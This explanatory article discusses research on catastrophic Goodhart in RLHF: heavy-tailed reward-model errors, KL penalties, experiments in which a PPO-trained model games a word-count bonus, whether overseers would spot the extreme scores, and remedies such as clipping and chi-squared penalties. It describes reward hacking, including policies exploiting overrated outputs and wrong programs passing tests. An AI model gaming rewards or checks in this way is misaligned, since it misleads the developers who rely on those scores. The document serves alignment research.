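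The 2023 post, *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, is in Thomas's voice alone only where Thomas recounts coming to think that the reassuring result for normal distributions was "a little too rosy". The practical advice is joint with Kwa. It concerns plans in which AI systems generate alignment research and people or other AI systems evaluate it. Thomas and Kwa wrote that such a plan needs at least one of the following:

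- a reason to believe that the evaluator's errors are light-tailed
- a reason why training on the evaluations would differ importantly from selecting outputs with high scores
- an explanation of why dependence between error and utility would help

They did not know whether the value of alignment plans is itself heavy-tailed, so they advised making the errors light-tailed to be safe.

The comments on the 2024 post contain a stronger prediction, almost certainly by Kwa, since the author's replies mention a change to the post's wording and describe the 2023 theorems as something "we proved last year". A reader asked what happens if error and utility are both heavy-tailed. Kwa answered that a KL penalty alone then allows any outcome, but that realistically error will be heavy-tailed, and more so than utility. The result would depend mostly on how good the most overrated outputs are, and Kwa did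 not expect them to be good. Kwa therefore thought developers should not train AI systems to maximize a fixed reward function of this kind.

When the reader asked why error should have the heavier tail, Kwa pointed to how common Goodhart's law is in the real world and how often reward hacking (getting reward in ways the designers did not intend) produces very high values. Kwa argued that most metrics work only because people notice when they stop tracking the goal and improve them. Kwa allowed that errors might stay smaller than utility if the reward model is as smart as the policy and developers keep updating it. The argument rests on general experience, and the exception matters because developers can collect new judgements on the policy's latest outputs.

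### Why the failure is possible but not inevitable

Kwa and colleagues describe the policies in Theorem 3 as one family among many that score well. With truly heavy-tailed rewards, the penalized objective has no maximum, so training has no optimal policy to approach and the result depends on the training dynamics. The divergence could shrink towards zero, which would mean catastrophic Goodhart, but the authors think reward and divergence are more likely to both grow, in which case utility might grow too.

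They still consider failure likely in some setups. One is to maximize a bounded function of the average reward, minus the KL penalty:

σ(E[U]) − β · KL(π‖π₀)

(The plus sign before the divergence in the paper must be a slip.) Suppose σ is a sigmoid, which levels off at 1. In the earlier power-law example, putting a weight of 0.01% on errors above a million added 150 to the average score and only 0.003 nats to the divergence. The sigmoid of 150 is almost exactly 1, so better answers would add almost nothing to the objective, while the divergence needed to produce them would still reduce it.

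A cap on the divergence is a more realistic case, because developers often hold the divergence near a target. The authors imagine an AI that can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it produces texts with extreme errors, and how extreme those errors are. It can gain reward by making the errors more extreme, and stay under the cap by producing them less often or lowering the quality of its other answers. Once the reward is large, lowering quality reduces it much less.

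For example, suppose V is standard normal and independent of an error with the tail x⁻³, and the divergence is capped at 0.5 nats. A policy that used all of that divergence to improve quality would raise average utility by 1. If the policy can also move weight onto errors above 1,000, it maximizes reward by producing them about 3% of the time, and average utility rises by only about 0.01. If it can reach errors above a million, average utility rises by about 0.00002.

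The authors add that any way of maximizing the penalized objective leads to very large rewards, and that extreme optimization of an imperfect proxy can make things worse than before. They cite 2021 work by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who found that an optimizer with limited resources, told about only some of the things people value, sacrifices the rest.

### Two demonstrations with artificial errors

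After feedback from reviewers, Kwa and colleagues added two experiments with deliberately heavy-tailed errors. The experiments show what such errors can do, but not whether real reward models have them.

In the first experiment, they drew error X and utility V independently from known distributions and ran 100 trials of best-of-N, with N ranging from 1 to 65,536. V followed either a normal distribution or a t-distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, which has a power-law tail. They gave V a standard deviation of 2 and X a standard deviation of 1, so that most of the variation in ordinary scores came from differences in utility.

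With normal errors, average utility rose steadily as N grew. The authors also tried lognormal errors and t-distributed errors with 3 or 5 degrees of freedom, each with both kinds of utility. In five of these six combinations, utility rose at first and began to fall at an N of around 100 or 1,000. In the sixth, which paired t-distributed errors with 5 degrees of freedom with t-distributed utility, they report a peak near N = 100,000 and then a decline. But they give the maximum N as 65,536, so one of the two figures must be wrong. With errors from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that its variance is infinite, utility never rose much above zero.

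In the second experiment, the authors trained Pythia 1B, a small language model, with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common RLHF algorithm. A reward model built from Pythia 1B stood in for true utility. The authors added a heavy-tailed bonus based on how many times an answer contained the word "the". The training software adjusted the KL penalty towards a target of 0.5, and the authors did not clip rewards.

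Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more often than usual. Later its answers used "the" a very large number of times, and the proxy reward passed 10^9. Answers were limited to 256 tokens, so the bonus for using "the" must have grown very steeply with the count. The authors caution that the result depends on the training settings, and that clipping the reward would prevent it.

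The PPO run shows that ordinary training can find and exploit a heavy-tailed error. It is weaker evidence for the low-divergence failure in Theorem 3, because the authors give no figures for the divergence or the true utility during training. The bonus was also easy to find, since every additional "the" raised the score.

### Whether developers would notice

Kwa's post originally warned that it could be impossible to distinguish a policy like the one in Theorem 3 from the base policy by observing its actions, because the two almost always behave the same. A reader objected that a policy learns to produce enormous scores only if some occur during training, and that rare scores large enough to change the policy should be easy for developers to catch as outliers. The reader made an exception for a model that had come to aim at reward itself, which might work out the reward function and then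 produce an extreme output it had never tried.

Kwa called this a fair criticism and changed "impossible" to "difficult". Kwa was still concerned, mainly about future reinforcement learning that optimizes better and is harder for people to inspect. An agent might, for instance, learn from situations it simulates internally. Kwa had no particular sense that the field was moving in this direction.

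The objection is strong for methods like PPO. If a policy put 0.01% of its weight on texts with errors above a million, it would produce about 100 of them in a million texts, and anyone checking the highest scores would see them. Such texts would also be hard to find in training. In the power-law example, the base policy produces one in every 10^18 texts, so training would have to reach them through texts with gradually rising scores, which would also be noticeable. Watching for outliers helps much less against ordinary overoptimization, where overrated texts can have unremarkable scores.

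Kwa also distinguishes this failure from a treacherous turn, in which an AI system with hidden goals behaves well until it has a good chance of achieving them. The policies in Theorem 3 don't need a hidden goal or any awareness of their situation.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to limit the reward for each text. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. A limit on each text's reward removes the enormous scores, which a bounded function of the average reward does not. Similarly, researchers who train agents on Atari games often clip each change in the game score to between −1 and 1.

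Clipping can do harm when extreme outcomes matter. The authors give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to account for huge gains or losses if its rewards were clipped. Suppose a trade earns 1 unit 99% of the time and loses 1,000 units 1% of the time. It loses 9.01 units on average, but with rewards clipped to between −1 and 1 it appears to earn 0.98.

Kwa's post also suggests limiting how much more probable the new policy can make any action. If no text can become more than 100 times as probable as under the base policy, an optimizer can at most select the top-scoring 1% of texts. In the power-law example, this raises the average error from 1.5 to about 7. A KL cap loose enough to allow the same selection would put no limit on the average error.

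Kwa compares this cap to a quantilizer, a design Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016 that picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of the base policy's actions. A cap of 100 ensures that no kind of harmful text becomes more than 100 times as common, even if the errors are adversarial. Kwa also claims that utility still ends up above the base policy's average, which the cap alone does not guarantee. The claim holds if error and utility are independent, but may fail if the most overrated texts tend to be bad.

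The cap also restricts good texts, so an excellent answer that the base policy writes once in a million attempts could appear at most once in 10,000. Applying the cap to each token instead of the whole text would make it much weaker. If each token could become at most 1.1 times as probable, a 133-token text could still become about 320,000 times as probable.

Another option is to replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence:

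χ²(π‖π₀) = Σ (π(x) − π₀(x))² / π₀(x)

The chi-squared divergence penalizes large increases in the probability of rare texts much more heavily than the KL divergence does. It is about 100,000 for the policy that puts a 1% weight on errors above 1,000, and about 10 billion for the policy that puts a 0.01% weight on errors above a million, even though the second policy has a smaller KL divergence. The average error can rise by at most √χ² times the standard deviation of the error under the base policy. If that standard deviation is finite, a chi-squared penalty therefore limits the average error even when the errors are heavy-tailed.

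In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025) proved a related limit on the gap between proxy and true reward. The limit depends on how well the two correlate under the base policy. Their chi-squared penalty also reduced reward hacking better in experiments in four realistic settings, including RLHF. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) had already used the chi-squared divergence against overoptimization in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, where their method trains a language model directly on preference data.

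A later forum commenter, probably Kwa again, praises the result of Laidlaw and colleagues but calls the method "pretty restrictive" in practice. The commenter argues that it will probably help only when the base policy is already capable, because the new policy cannot become exponentially more likely to reach any outcome. For example, making a one-in-a-million solution appear half the time gives a KL divergence of about 6 nats but a chi-squared divergence of 250,000.

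### Rewards that a program can check

Willison (2024) quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who called a reward model "just a vibe check" and said that a language model soon learns to game it. Karpathy also said that nobody had convincingly shown large-scale reinforcement learning on actual rewards in an open domain, because such rewards are hard to define for tasks like summarizing an article.

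For mathematics and programming, developers can replace the reward model with an automatic check. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, released in January 2025, with rules that checked its answers and their format. DeepSeek avoided a learned reward model because of reward hacking, but kept a KL penalty. In March 2025, ByteDance and Tsinghua University published DAPO, a training method that scored mathematics answers as right or wrong and dropped the KL penalty. Its developers reasoned that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point.

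The KL penalty remained common elsewhere. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (June 2025) describes KL divergence as a "predominant" way of regularizing reinforcement learning. *Lecture 10* of Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book course includes a KL penalty in the standard reward for language models.

Bounded rewards rule out the failure in Theorem 3. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, a policy with a KL divergence of d nats from the reference policy can raise the average reward by at most √(d/2), which is 0.07 at 0.01 nats. The remaining danger is that the check accepts bad answers.

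Suppose the base policy solves a programming task correctly 10% of the time, and 1% of the time writes a wrong program that passes the tests. With a KL penalty, the optimal policy makes all passing programs more probable by the same factor, so as β goes to zero, the policy is right 10 times out of 11. Without the penalty, every policy that always passes is optimal, including one that writes only wrong programs, and which one training produces depends on the training dynamics. The penalty helps little when correct programs are rarer than cheats. If the base policy were right only once in 10,000 times and still cheated 1% of the time, the optimal policy would be right about 1% of the time.

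Automatic checks also don't cover many of the tasks for which developers use RLHF. DeepSeek used learned reward models for general requests when it trained R1, the successor to R1-Zero. Rewards that are easy to check can also be unbounded. For example, a program can read an account balance, but the balance has no natural maximum, and Kwa expects heavy tails for rewards such as wealth.
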